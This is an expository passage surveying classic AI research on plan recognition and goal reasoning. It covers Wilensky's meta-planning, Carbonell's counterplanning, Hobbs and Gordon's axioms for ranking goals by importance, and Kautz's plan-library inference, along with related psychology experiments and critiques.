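Her objection is less of a problem for a program that reads stories than for an observer of real people. The writer of a two-sentence story relies on ideas that readers share, so the popular idea of marriage may be what the program needs, provided that it has Jimmy's version as well as John's. A real husband acts on his own idea of marriage, which Quinn argues he develops during the marriage, so a stored list of what marriage is for could easily give the wrong reason for what he does.

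### Planning problems as goals

An observer can know that two goals conflict and still not know what the agent will do next. Wilensky's meta-planning addresses this by making resolving the conflict a goal of its own, called a meta-goal. The known ways of resolving conflicts are called meta-plans, and the planner searches for one just as it would search for a plan to get food.

Ordinary goals come from themes, such as hunger. Meta-goals come from four very general principles that Wilensky called meta-themes:

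1. Don't waste resources.
2. Achieve as many goals as possible.
3. Maximise the value of the goals achieved.
4. Avoid impossible goals.

Wilensky's planner PANDORA first proposed two separate trips to the store for a man who needs nails and a hammer. Because the trips shared preconditions, PANDORA followed its principle against waste and adopted the meta-goal of combining the plans. It then produced a single trip to buy both.

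John's newspaper shows what happens when goals conflict. A planner in his place would work through these steps, trying the most specific remedy first.

1. **Detecting the conflict.** The planner simulates walking out to the paper and finds that John would get wet. A component called the Noticer watches for situations that other parts of the program have asked to hear about, and it reports the conflict. The principle of achieving as many goals as possible then produces the meta-goal of resolving it.
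2. **A stored remedy.** People have ready-made plans for common conflicts, and the one for having to go out in the rain is to wear a raincoat. John cannot find his.
3. **Another plan for the same goal.** The planner works out which part of the plan causes the trouble, which is going outside, and searches its memory for a way of getting the paper without that step. It finds Fido.
4. **Another plan for the goal above.** If John has no dog, the planner can ask why he wants the paper at all. He wants to know the news, and listening to the radio would serve.
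5. **Changing the circumstances.** The planner can also leave the plans alone and alter whatever makes them clash. This is what the sick man does when he asks his boss to postpone the meeting. It can work even when the goals themselves exclude each other, as when John wants to live both in San Francisco and near Mary, who lives in New York, and tries to persuade her to move.
6. **Giving something up.** If nothing has worked, the principle of maximising value takes over. The planner compares the sets of goals it could still achieve and chooses the most valuable.

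In the last step, the planner can also consider partly achieving a goal. Wilensky's example is running to the newspaper to get less wet. Suppose having the newspaper is worth 5 to John, staying completely dry is worth 4, and arriving damp instead of soaked is worth 2. Staying indoors gives him 4, walking gives him 5, and running gives him 7. These numbers are invented, but Wilensky did assume that a planner can put all its goals on one scale and calculate the value of a set of goals from the values of its members. He said he had discussed elsewhere, but by no means resolved, what makes one goal more valuable than another.

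Earlier planners dealt with conflicts through "critics", routines that intervened when a plan went wrong. Wilensky objected that a critic has to contain the solution, while a meta-goal specifies only the problem, so the planner can use everything else it knows or accept a plan whose flaw is minor. His argument for explicit knowledge that a planner and an understander can share also applied here. He admitted that simulating hypothetical worlds and reasoning about plans in this way had drawbacks, but argued that any adequate planner would have to accept them.

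In 1981 PANDORA was mostly a design. Wilensky's group was using it to model the hardware store example, several goal conflicts, and a person who has to cook dinner during a power failure, when most normal plans do not work. *PANDORA* (Faletti, 1982) describes a working program that planned for everyday situations and for a system advising Unix users. The program revised its plans as it carried them out.

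### What a choice tells the observer

An observer can run the same steps backwards. When the new version of PAM detected a conflict in a story, it assigned the character the meta-goal of resolving it and tried to interpret his next actions as a meta-plan. PAM therefore needs no separate rule to explain why John sends his dog, Fido, for the paper, because it already predicts that he will look for a way to get the paper and stay dry.

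| What John does in the rain | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|
| Looks for a raincoat | He wants to stay dry and still means to go out |
| Sends the dog | He wants the paper itself, and does not mind the dog getting wet |
| Turns on the radio | He wanted the paper for the news |
| Walks out and gets soaked | Having the paper is worth more to him than staying dry |
| Runs out and back | He wants both, and accepts getting a little wet |

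Some objects are almost enough to reveal a conflict between goals. Wilensky observed that a raincoat is defined by its role in keeping people dry when they have to go out, and a diet pill by its role in resolving the conflict between hunger and losing weight. An observer who sees John carrying a raincoat can therefore infer that he wants both to go out and to stay dry.

The inference from getting soaked to valuing the paper holds only if John knew that it was raining and had no better way of getting the paper. If he forgot that he owns an umbrella, he got soaked because of a lapse of memory. Turning on the radio is ambiguous too, since he may have wanted the crossword most and settled for the news. To infer an agent's values from a choice, the observer has to know which options the agent thought he had.

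Hammond and Seifert (1992), in *A Vocabulary for Indexing Plan Interactions and Repairs*, described the causes in the newspaper story more exactly. John's plan has a precondition (being outside) which, together with an existing state (rain), violates something he wants to preserve (being dry). He can therefore avoid the precondition, change the state or prevent the violation. Lifting a hot pot from a stove has the same structure. Pushing the pot with a stick avoids touching it, waiting lets it cool, and a pot holder prevents the burn. Their description also distinguishes cases that look alike. Sending somebody else works for the newspaper if the substitute does not mind the rain, but not for the pot, which would burn the other person as well.

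To test this, they gave people six problems with the same structure, such as going jogging after dark or picking up an exam while avoiding the professor, and asked what they would really do. They had divided the three kinds of repair into nine strategies in advance, and 93% of the answers fitted one of these. They classed the remaining 7% as "other". The nine strategies include waiting, hurrying, finding another plan and putting up with the consequences, so few sensible answers would fall outside them. The result suggests that the list is nearly complete for conflicts of this kind. It is weaker evidence that people choose among strategies by analysing causes, and it does not directly show how people interpret others, because the participants were saying what they would do themselves.

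### Do readers track related goals more easily?

Following several goals at once takes effort, and the amount may depend on how the goals are related. Sharkey and Bower measured this effort with reaction times in *The Integration of Goals and Actions in Text Understanding*. In each trial, participants read up to four goals of one character, in the form "John wanted: to eat a hamburger". Each goal stayed on the screen for three seconds, with a one-second pause before the next. Then "And so John" appeared for a second, followed by an action, such as going to McDonald's. Participants pressed one button if the action fulfilled any of the goals and another if it did not.

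They expected goals to compete for a limited supply of activation, which spreads from one idea in memory to others connected with it. If a character has K goals, an activation of A is split equally among them, so each receives A/K. Ideas with less activation take longer to check, so three unrelated goals should slow people down, but overlapping goals should not, because their shares add up at any action that serves all of them. For example, wanting to live outdoors, work in a forest and build physical strength all lead to becoming a lumberjack, which receives A/3 + A/3 + A/3 = A, the same as with a single goal.

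The first experiment compared one goal, three independent goals and three overlapping goals. People responded as quickly with three overlapping goals as with one, and more slowly with three independent goals than in either of the other conditions (p < .001), whether the correct answer was yes or no.

The second experiment used two or four goals, which were either independent or in conflicting pairs, such as wanting hamburgers for dinner and wanting Chinese food the same evening. People responded more slowly with four goals than with two, as Bower had found in an earlier study of independent goals. When the action was unrelated to any of the goals, people rejected it faster after conflicting goals than after independent ones. When the action did fulfil a goal, they were also slightly faster after conflicting goals, but the difference was not significant.

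| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Three overlapping goals against one goal | No difference in speed |
| Three independent goals against three overlapping goals | Independent goals slower |
| Four goals against two goals | Four goals slower |
| Conflicting against independent pairs, unrelated action | Conflicting pairs faster |
| Conflicting against independent pairs, matching action | No significant difference |

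Sharkey and Bower do not report mean times or the number of participants, so a reader cannot tell whether the differences were a few hundredths of a second or half a second.

The results show that relations between goals affect how quickly people connect an action with them, which a program that treats every goal as a separate item would not predict. But part of the advantage for overlapping goals might come from the task. Someone who checks three independent goals in turn will need two checks on average to find the matching one, while with overlapping goals the first check always succeeds. This cannot explain the quick "no" answers, which would require checking all three goals. Perhaps people remembered the three outdoor goals as a single theme and rejected whatever did not fit it.

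A shared theme is also the most likely reason for the results with conflicting goals. Hamburgers and Chinese food are both dinner, so people can immediately reject anything unrelated to food. Sharkey and Bower recognised this problem and were planning trials with wrong actions that did fit the theme, where they expected the advantage to disappear. The task did not require people to notice that John could not have both dinners. The experiments therefore support a network of associations in which related goals share connections, but they do not show whether readers recognise a conflict as such or form a meta-goal of resolving it. Participants were also told the goals instead of having to infer them, and the experiments did not test competition, concord or subsumption.

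### When another agent is in the way

An agent can settle a conflict between its own goals by itself, but in goal competition the other agent has plans too and may change them in response. Carbonell used the term "counterplanning" for acting against another agent's plans or protecting one's own from interference. He built it into POLITICS, a program that read short accounts of international disputes and answered questions about them.

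POLITICS had a separate model of each side's goals for each ideology it could use. In its model of an American conservative, the main Soviet goal was world domination, whereas in its model of an American liberal, the main goal of both countries was world peace. When given the news that Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty, the conservative version predicted that the United States would lose the canal and that Russia would then try to control it, and it recommended that Congress vote against the treaty. The same reasoning with the liberal goals could produce a different interpretation of the same event. This was intended, but it means the program's account of Soviet intentions came largely from the ideology it had been given.

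Carbonell illustrated the process with a guard who wants to stop a prisoner escaping. If the guard does not know the prisoner's plan, he first tries to find it out, perhaps by asking or threatening him. If that fails, he asks himself what he would do in the prisoner's place. If he thinks of stealing the key, he keeps it well away from the cell, because that plan depends on reaching it. He then watches in case the prisoner finds a way round this or tries something else. If the guard cannot think of any likely plan, he has no particular step to block, but he can still point a gun at the prisoner and threaten to kill him if he moves, so that escaping becomes incompatible with staying alive. The guard should give up if stopping the escape would be worse for him than the escape itself, for instance if he would have to hold the gun for the prisoner's whole sentence.

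The guard's guess about the key is plan recognition without any observed action. He starts from the prisoner's known goal and uses his own knowledge of planning to predict what the prisoner would do. This works only to the extent that the two men know the same things. If the prisoner has found a loose drain cover that the guard doesn't know about, the guard will protect the key but leave the drain unguarded.

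The prisoner also has to make inferences about the guard. If he thinks the guard opposes him only for the salary, he can offer a bribe. If he thinks the guard cares more about staying alive than about stopping escapes, he can claim that the prison is about to blow up. He can also ignore the guard's reasons and deal with the obstacle itself. A guard who keeps the keys away blocks a precondition, while one who watches constantly takes away the time the prisoner needs to dig a tunnel, so the prisoner has to respond differently to each.

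Carbonell wrote such responses as rules. Each rule has conditions that the program can check with little computation, others that may need more inference, and an action to take if all the conditions hold. He estimated that about forty rules were enough for most situations. Under one of the most important, if X and Y cannot both get what they want, X should threaten something that matters more to Y, so that Y abandons the original goal to protect it. In the party story, John notices that Mary prefers Bill, so he phones the host from next door and says that Bill's house is on fire. To connect the call with courtship, the observer must see that the two men are competing and that Bill will leave to save his house.

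A program with this knowledge can note that competing agents may act against each other, and look for a suitable rule only after one of them has acted. Carbonell preferred this to predicting every move the agents might make, which he thought would take too much computation and was not what people do. His example is the oil embargo that Arab states imposed after the United States supported Israel in the 1973 war. The Arab states wanted to prevent that support. The embargo threatened the American oil supply, which mattered more to the United States than supporting Israel and which it could not restore by itself, so the Arab states could offer to end the embargo in return for an end to the aid. Carbonell remarked that few people had foreseen the embargo but that almost everyone understood it once it came.

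Explaining an action afterwards is easier than predicting it, but it is also a weaker test of the explanation. With forty general rules, a program has a good chance of finding one that fits whatever happened. If the Arab states had offered the United States cheaper oil, a different rule would have explained the offer as a bargain, because another of Carbonell's strategies is to give an opponent something else that he wants. In his example, Johnny gets to ride the bicycle he and Billy are arguing over by giving Billy a candy bar. Competing agents may even work together, as when two outlaws each want all the money on a train but neither can rob it alone. Knowing that two agents compete therefore narrows down the possible reasons for an action much more than it narrows down the possible actions.

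Later work on story generation defined such situations without a list of strategies. Ware, Young and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level*, objected that Carbonell's model needed detailed knowledge of each situation and special rules for choosing a counterplan. In their definition, a conflict occurs when a character forms a plan and another event thwarts it, or would have thwarted it had the event succeeded. The event may belong to the same character's plan for a different goal, which is close to Wilensky's goal conflict, or to another character's plan, which is close to his goal competition. It may also be an accident or a force of nature, which Wilensky's five relations don't cover. Two people who want the same thing but have made no plans to get it are not yet in conflict, and Ware and colleagues call their situation tension.

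Their program represents a plan as steps joined by causal links, each of which records that an earlier step provides something a later step needs. Earlier planners of this type looked for steps that might break a link and ruled out these conflicts to guarantee that the plan would succeed. Their program keeps some of these conflicts and marks the actions that a character intended but never carried out. They also describe how conflicts differ, for example in how evenly matched the characters are and how much each has to lose, and report two experiments with human participants to support their definitions.

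In their Wild West example, a snake bites the son of a rancher named Hank, who steals medicine from the general store to heal the boy. The sheriff kills Hank in a shootout before he can take it home, and the shopkeeper takes the medicine back. Hank's intention is available to the program because the program generated his plan. An observer would see only the theft and the killing, and would have to explain the theft by a later step, healing the boy, that never took place.

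## Ranking goals by importance: Hobbs and Gordon's axioms

Hank the rancher would presumably prefer not to rob a store. To understand why he does, an observer has to see that healing his son matters more to him than avoiding trouble with the sheriff. Wilensky's planner compared the values of goals in such cases, but Wilensky had not settled what makes one goal more valuable than another. Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon gave a partial answer in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2010). In their account, a goal is more important to an agent than anything the agent wants only for the sake of that goal.

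This answer is part of a larger set of logical axioms about goals. Thirty-two years before the paper appeared, Wilensky's thesis described PAM, a program that read a story and produced explanations. Hobbs and Gordon instead wrote axioms for a program to reason with, and they report no working plan recogniser or experiment.

### A theory of how people think they think

Hobbs and Gordon, both at the University of Southern California, wanted to write down the inferences people make when they think about their own and others' goals. They were describing "the way people think they think", not how minds work. Suppose a woman says she went to the kitchen because she was hungry. A psychologist might discover that the smell of bread drew her there before she felt any hunger, but the theory only has to capture the link between hunger and kitchens that she and her listener take for granted.

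The axioms could therefore describe common sense accurately even if common-sense explanations of behavior are wrong. In *Decision-Making and Goals*, Carruthers (2025) uses scientific work on how people make decisions to question the standard account of action in terms of beliefs and desires. If he is right, a program with Hobbs and Gordon's axioms might still follow a story well, because the writer gives characters the reasons readers expect, but it would be less reliable at predicting what a real person will do.

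To decide which concepts the theory had to include, Gordon first collected 372 strategies from ten fields, including politics, personal relationships, artistic performance and warfare. One came from a concert pianist, who memorised difficult passages by watching his hands as he practised, so that the sight of them would guide him on stage. Gordon rewrote each strategy in general terms, leaving out details such as the piano, and sorted the concepts he had used into 48 areas. *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology* (Hobbs and Gordon, 2005) reports that thirty of these areas, with 635 concepts, concerned psychology. Gordon and his colleagues then studied how English expresses these ideas and ended with a list of 528 concepts. The area of goals alone had 27 kinds of goal, such as the goal of knowing something, which the words "curious" and "nosiness" imply.

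Gordon and Hobbs started with coverage of the full range of concepts, which was unusual. According to *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, a chapter of their 2017 book *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, most researchers in the field worked first on competency, meaning that a program can solve problems with the axioms, and left coverage to others. Dawson (2017), in *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans*, says the book took fifteen years to produce and contains 1,400 axioms, in 29 theories of psychology and 16 background theories of matters such as time and causality. Gordon explains on his project page that they used standard predicate calculus, the ordinary language of logic, so that other people could reuse the theories.

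Hobbs and Gordon rarely tried to define a concept completely. More often they wrote axioms stating what the concept implies and what implies it, and each added axiom ruled out some unintended meaning. In *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals* (2014), they explain why a few axioms are not enough. An early version of one large knowledge base had only one axiom for "near": if A is near B, then B is near A. The same is true of "far", so the axiom did not distinguish the two.

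### Wanting the cause because one wants the effect

The central axiom concerns how one goal gives rise to another. Hobbs and Gordon's first version is that if an agent wants something, the agent also wants whatever causes it. They then correct this rule in several steps, and the result, slightly simplified, is:

goal(e₂, a) ∧ believe(a, e₁ causes e₂) ∧ etc → goal(e₁, a) ∧ subgoal(e₁, e₂, a)

Here a is the agent, and e₁ and e₂ are "eventualities", which are states or events that may or may not happen. If the agent wants e₂ and believes that e₁ would cause it, then by default the agent wants e₁ as a subgoal of e₂. In the full axiom, wanting e₂ also causes the agent to want e₁. For example, flipping a switch turns on a light, so wanting the light on causes a person to want to flip the switch. A program can therefore explain why the person wants to flip the switch by naming the goal of having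 the light on.

The agent has to believe in the causal link, but the link doesn't have to exist. A footballer may put on his lucky socks because he believes they help his team win. An observer needs to know about this belief to apply the axiom, because the facts about football don't connect the socks with winning.

The "etc" condition stands for all the unlisted things that would also have to be true. Without it, an agent would have to want every cause of every goal, so someone who wants to be in Paris would want to take the train, the plane and the bus. The condition makes the rule defeasible, meaning that a program can draw the conclusion and withdraw it later. Hobbs and Gordon attribute the exceptions partly to "the mystery of the agent's free choice".

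The condition also has to block some absurd chains. In an example they take from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, making a car lighter causes it to go faster, and taking out the engine makes it lighter. If a driver wants a faster car, the rule could give him the subgoal of a lighter car and then the subgoal of removing the engine. The subgoal relation is also transitive:

subgoal(e₁, e₂, a) ∧ subgoal(e₂, e₃, a) → subgoal(e₁, e₃, a)

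Removing the engine would then be a subgoal of going faster. The transitivity axiom has no "etc", so a program has to block this inference at an earlier step, by not assuming the "etc" that would give the driver the goal of removing the engine.

A second rule of the same form covers things that enable a goal without causing it. Hobbs and Gordon use the term "causal complex" for all the states and events that together guarantee an effect. For the light to come on, these include an intact bulb, sound wiring, power in the city and somebody flipping the switch. People usually call the flip the cause because the rest is normally in place. To have e₁ as a subgoal of e₂, an agent must believe that e₁ belongs to a causal complex for e₂. A misprint in the 2010 paper's version of this condition puts e₂ in its own causal complex, which Hobbs and Gordon corrected in 2014.

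### Causing something without trying to

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and sees the agent do something that brings it about, can't conclude from that alone that the agent was trying to bring it about. Hobbs and Gordon give the example of Pat, who wants to meet Chris. Pat drives to the grocery store, not knowing that Chris is shopping there. His drive is part of a causal complex that leads to their meeting, but he wasn't trying to meet Chris.

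Their definition of trying therefore includes a reason as well as a result. An agent tries to bring about e₁ when all of the following hold:

1. e₁ is a goal of the agent.
2. The agent has some action e₂ as a subgoal of e₁.
3. The agent performs e₂.
4. Having e₂ as a subgoal causes the agent to perform it.

Pat fails the second condition, since nothing he believes would make driving to the store a way to meet Chris. The fourth condition is still necessary. If Pat had heard that Chris would be there and decided to go, but then forgot and went because he was out of milk, he would have had the subgoal and performed the action without trying to meet Chris.

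This is the gap Schmidt saw between what an action makes possible and why the agent did it. Given that Pat wanted to meet Chris and drove to the store where Chris was shopping, PAM's second step was to check whether the drive could begin a plan for that goal. It could, so PAM would probably have treated the drive as an attempt to meet Chris. To avoid this mistake, an observer needs evidence about what Pat knew or what he would have done in other circumstances, such as whether he would have turned the car round if he had found out that Chris had left for the post office.

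In Hobbs and Gordon's axioms, an agent succeeds when it tries to bring about an outcome and the attempt causes that outcome. It fails when it tries and the outcome does not occur. An agent can also try and get the outcome for some other reason. Hobbs and Gordon give the example of a student who studies for a final exam in order to pass a course. She gets zero on the exam, but the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. She was lucky and did not succeed, because her studying did not cause her to pass. Someone who saw only her studying and her course grade would conclude that she had succeeded.

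The definition also allows an agent to try to achieve conflicting goals. A student who studies for an exam and then drinks all night before it may be trying both to pass and to have a good time, so the drinking does not show that the studying was insincere.

### A single goal at the top

PAM stopped asking for reasons when it reached a theme, such as hunger or love. Hobbs and Gordon go on to one last goal, which they call thriving:

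agent(a) → goal(thrive(a), a)

Hobbs and Gordon assume that each agent has a single plan, always under revision, and that everything in it serves the goal of thriving. More specific goals follow from the agent's beliefs about what will make it thrive. Carbonell (1982) had treated the origin of goals as a question in its own right in *Where Do Goals Come From*. The thriving axiom lets a theory of planning set most of that question aside, because every goal except thriving is a means to something else. Hobbs and Gordon call the assumption "formally convenient" and do not present it as a discovery about people.

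Hobbs and Gordon also decline to define thriving, since people and cultures differ over what it consists of. For most people it includes staying alive, eating and having pleasant experiences. But a soldier may believe he thrives best when his country does, and may die for it, while a religious ascetic may live in pain for the sake of eternal life. An action that harms the agent can still be aimed at thriving, because the agent may have a false belief about what brings it.

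Saying that a man crossed the road in order to thrive doesn't explain why he crossed, because that top goal fits any action he could have taken. All the useful information is in the agent's beliefs about what leads to thriving, and an observer needs some way to learn these. In 2005 Hobbs and Gordon proposed using goal themes, which they treated as sets of goals that members of a group share. For example, a person who sees an enemy soldier can infer a good deal about his goals without knowing him.

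### Deriving the order of importance

If every goal serves thriving, an agent's plan resembles a tree with thriving at the top. Hobbs and Gordon propose that the higher a goal is in the tree, the more important it is, because the agent would have to replan more if that goal became impossible. A student who meant to study at the library can study at home if the library is closed, but she may have to rethink her degree if she can't pass the course at all.

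One goal can serve several others, so ranking goals by height alone would be misleading. Sleep might help someone look good in a photograph, but it isn't trivial if it also keeps her healthy. Hobbs and Gordon therefore rank a goal below another only if every reason for wanting it depends on its serving the other. They express this with two definitions that apply to a set of goals S, which often has only one member.

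- **Upper-bound supergoal.** A goal g is an upper bound of S if every member of S is a subgoal of g, and every supergoal of every member is g itself, a subgoal of g or a supergoal of g.
- **Least upper-bound supergoal.** A goal g is the least upper bound of S if it is an upper bound of S and is a subgoal of every other upper bound.

The ranking follows from these:

lub(g, {e}, a) → moreImportant(g, e, a)

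The relation is also transitive, at least by default. In a student's plan, for example, studying serves passing, passing serves graduating, and graduating serves thriving. Sleeping also serves passing, because she thinks better when rested, and it serves health, which serves thriving directly.

| Goal | Its supergoals | Upper bounds | Least upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | Passing, graduating, thriving | Passing, graduating, thriving | Passing |
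| Passing | Graduating, thriving | Graduating, thriving | Graduating |
| Graduating | Thriving | Thriving | Thriving |
| Health | Thriving | Thriving | Thriving |
| Sleeping | Passing, graduating, health, thriving | Thriving | Thriving |

The supergoals of studying form a single chain. Passing is at the bottom, so it is the least upper bound and is more important to her than studying. By transitivity, graduating and thriving are also more important to her than studying.

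Passing fails the test for ranking above sleeping, because sleeping also serves health, which is neither a subgoal nor a supergoal of passing. Graduating fails for the same reason, and health fails because sleeping also serves passing. Under the axioms, only thriving ranks above sleeping, since all her other reasons for sleeping are subgoals of thriving. Neither studying nor sleeping ranks above the other, since neither is a means to the other.

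Hobbs and Gordon's own summary is looser than their formal version. They write that one thing is more important than another if the second is "in the service of" the first. On that wording, passing would outrank sleeping for a student, because sleeping helps her pass. The formal version is better because sleep also serves her health, so she has reason to sleep even when it doesn't help her pass.

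The formal version requires the observer to know all of the agent's reasons. If he has not noticed that the student cares about her health, he will conclude that passing outranks sleeping. Any further reason for sleeping, however slight, removes that ranking, even a wish to avoid having bags under her eyes at a party. Kautz needed a similar assumption of completeness to infer a larger activity from a man getting a gun.

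Where the axioms do rank goals, the ranking helps an observer predict what the agent will do. If the student cannot study because she has lost her notes, an observer can expect her to look for another way to pass, perhaps by borrowing a friend's notes. If she cannot sleep, coffee may replace sleep as a way to pass but does nothing for her health, so what she does instead could show whether she wanted to sleep for the exam or for her health.

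### From goals to events and things

People call events and objects important as well as goals, such as a meeting, a letter or a key. Hobbs and Gordon derive an event's importance from the goals it affects, which are those that the event implies will or will not be achieved. Failing the course matters to the student because passing it does, so an event's importance doesn't depend on whether it is good or bad for her. If a goal is more important than the whole set of goals an event affects, it is also more important than the event.

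Things get their importance from their properties and from the events that involve them. If a textbook affects the student's goals only because she can study from it, then passing is more important to her than the textbook. The textbook could matter more if it had been a present from her grandmother.

Hobbs and Gordon also state these rules in the other direction. If the set of goals an event affects is more important than something, so is the event. But their axioms never place a set of goals above anything, so these rules can't be used as they stand. The axioms can show that passing outranks the textbook, but not that the textbook outranks a pencil case. That would require a further axiom, such as one stating that a set of goals is at least as important as its most important member. Hobbs and Gordon do say that other properties may constrain the ordering.

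### When the ordering is silent

At midnight before the exam, the student has to choose between studying and sleeping, and the ordering does not rank one above the other. A goal seldom competes with its own subgoals, because there is no point in giving up passing in order to study. Hard choices are usually between goals on different branches of the plan, which the axioms tend not to rank. Hobbs and Gordon acknowledge that their theory leaves open which goal should take priority, and they treat this as a problem in constructing the plan. Their book has a separate chapter on the subject, *Goal Management* (2017).

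The axioms have more trouble with the liquor store owner in PAM's robbery. Readers know at once that staying alive matters more to him than the money. He has to be alive to keep the money, so the rule for enabling conditions makes staying alive a subgoal of keeping it. Staying alive also serves nearly all his other goals, so its least upper bound is thriving, and the axioms do not rank it against the money. Hobbs and Gordon's reason for ranking goals would give the right answer, because his death would ruin all his plans and losing the money would ruin only a few. But their axioms compare a goal only with what it serves, regardless of how many other goals depend on it.

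An older solution was to write the rankings by hand. In Carbonell's POLITICS program, each ideology had a goal tree with priorities and links between goals and subgoals. The conservative model made the containment of communism a primary American goal and a strong defence a means to it. One could derive containment's higher rank from Hobbs and Gordon's axioms if defence served no other goal. In the liberal model, humanitarian goals were more important than a strong defence. Neither is obviously a means to the other, so the programmer had to supply the ranking.

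POLITICS needed such rankings for its rule about threatening what an opponent values more, which it applied by searching the opponent's goal tree for a more important goal. Carbonell assumed that the actors know one another's main motives. Rankings could also help a reader anticipate events. In a continuation of Carbonell's train robbery story, one of the outlaws, Jesse James, shoots his partner and takes all the money. A reader who knew in enough detail how James ranked his goals might have expected this.

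Carbonell also noticed that people do not always give up the less important goal. They rarely give up something they already have, even to pursue something more important to them. Few people leave a job to spend their time applying for a better one. An observer who saw a woman stay in her job might infer that she prefers it to the better one, when she is only unwilling to give up what she has.

Wilensky's single numerical scale would always give a ranking or a tie. For the student, the numbers also need to reflect how much an action helps, which the importance axioms leave out. Hobbs and Gordon say that a more complete theory would include how an event affects the likelihood of the agent's goals.

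Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 10 to her. Two more hours of study would raise her chance of passing by 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Two more hours of sleep would raise it by only 5 points, worth 0.5, but would also raise her chance of feeling well the next day by 50 points. If feeling well is worth h, the sleep is worth 0.5 + 0.5h. Sleep is the better choice if h is greater than 2, so an observer who knew the other numbers and saw her go to bed could infer that feeling well is worth at least 2 to her, assuming that she chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such weights from behaviour.

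The disadvantage is that somebody has to justify the numbers. The subgoal axioms require only the agent's reasons, which people can often state, whereas few students could say how many points of health they would exchange for a pass. In 2014 Hobbs and Gordon defined how serious a threat is, adding likelihood without using numbers. One threat is more serious than another if it is more likely or affects something more important, and the two are equal in the other respect.

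This again leaves some cases unranked. A fire in the student's building would be worse than a noisy neighbour but is much less likely, so the definition does not determine which threat is more serious. Hobbs and Gordon compare such a scale with ordering places by how far north and how far east they are. Seattle is north of Boston and Boston is east of Seattle, so neither comes first unless we decide that, say, north takes precedence. A rule that the student's health always takes precedence over her grades would settle every conflict between them, but she would have to go to bed even when an extra ten minutes of study would save her degree.

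### McDermott's objection to logical common sense

Long before this work, researchers had disputed whether logic was the right tool for common sense at all. In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge in first-order logic. Drew McDermott (1987) recounts in *A critique of pure reason* that the idea appealed partly because researchers could study how to represent knowledge without being tied to particular computer programs. McDermott had taken part in this programme but now turned against it. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the paper, names Jerry Hobbs among those who had held the position it attacks, along with McDermott himself and James Allen, whose work on speech acts relied on backward inference rules.

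Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, took McDermott's target to be the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. He largely agreed with the criticism. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. John McCarthy, a founder of the logical approach, wrote in his notes *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) that some of the difficulties were real and others imaginary. He remained optimistic but thought solving them all might take a long time.

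Plan recognition supports McDermott's side, because an observer cannot deduce a goal from an action. A logical theory that allowed only valid deductions would be of little use for the observer's main task.

Hobbs and Gordon can answer that they use logic to state what people know, and do not claim that people or programs reason with that knowledge only by deduction. Their "etc" conditions allow a program to jump to conclusions and retract them. They assume the program would apply the axioms by weighted abduction, which works backwards from observations and penalizes each assumption, though they say another method could replace it. They also do not present logic as a theory of how people actually think, since their subject is people's beliefs about their own thinking.

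This answers the charge about deduction well, but it does not address the separation from programs that Hayes had found attractive. When PAM lacked a rule, it failed to explain a sentence, and its programmer could see the failure. With a set of axioms on paper, people can fail to notice a rule that never applies, like the one that needs a set of goals to be more important than something. Checking by hand gets harder as the set grows, and Hobbs told Dawson that a computer would need about 10 million axioms to mimic human intelligence. He hoped that people could write the first 10,000 carefully and that computers would learn the rest from those examples.

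The program's interpretation also depends heavily on how it handles "etc". Suppose it knows that Pat wants to meet Chris and observes Pat driving to the store. If it assumes Pat had heard that Chris would be there, it can conclude that he is trying to meet Chris. It can instead assume that Pat is out of milk. Hobbs and Gordon's axioms allow both explanations but don't assign costs to the assumptions, so the program needs another source for those costs before it can choose.

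## Choosing between explanations that all fit

Hobbs and Gordon's axioms allow two explanations of Pat's drive to the store, so a program has to choose between them. PAM kept whichever explanation it found first. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers developed more careful rules. Some preferred the explanation with the fewest separate plans, some the one whose assumptions had the lowest total weight, and some the most probable one. These rules can lead to different explanations of the same observations, such as a man with a gun.

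### Assuming a complete library

Henry Kautz and James Allen published a theory based on counting plans in 1986, and Kautz gave a full version in his 1991 chapter. They wanted the observer's conclusions to follow by ordinary deduction, which requires more than the closed-world assumption. Their plan library separates top-level activities, which are not part of anything larger, from their steps. In the gun example, the top-level activities are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque.

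The observer makes four assumptions:

1. The library lists every kind of each activity. If it contains three sauces, and a cook is making a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto, the cook must be making marinara.
2. Two activities are separate unless the library contains something that is both. A cook making a pasta dish is therefore not making a meat dish, at least until someone adds meat ravioli to the library.
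3. Every step that someone takes belongs to one of the activities that include it in the library.
4. The agent is pursuing as few top-level activities as the observations allow.

Suppose a man gets a gun and then goes to a bank. By the third assumption, he got the gun to hunt or to commit a robbery, and he went to the bank to commit a robbery or to cash a cheque. By the fourth, he is engaged in only one activity if one can account for both actions. Only robbery can, so he must be robbing the bank. If the observer knows that he is not, no single activity accounts for both actions. The program then allows two, so he must be hunting and cashing a cheque.

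Kautz derives the first three assumptions from the library using circumscription, John McCarthy's technique of assuming, roughly, that nothing of a certain kind has happened unless the known facts require it. In the gun example, this rules out the possibility that the man got the gun for no reason, rather than as part of a larger activity.

The fourth assumption needs a separate step, because circumscription ranks one situation above another only if the first removes events from the second and adds none. Replacing a hunting trip and a cashed cheque with a robbery removes two activities but adds a new one, so circumscription ranks neither explanation above the other. Kautz's program therefore has to count the activities as well.

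When several explanations are equally simple, the program concludes whatever they have in common. If a cook makes noodles, it can predict that the cook will boil water before identifying the dish. It can also follow several tasks at once. In one example, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". The program's library contains two activities. Someone renaming a file may copy it and delete the original, and someone modifying a file copies it as a backup, edits it and deletes the backup. Neither activity includes two copies, so the user must be doing two things. Deleting "foo" fits only renaming it, since a user who was modifying "foo" would delete "bar" instead. The user may be renaming or modifying "jack", and the program does not choose between the two.

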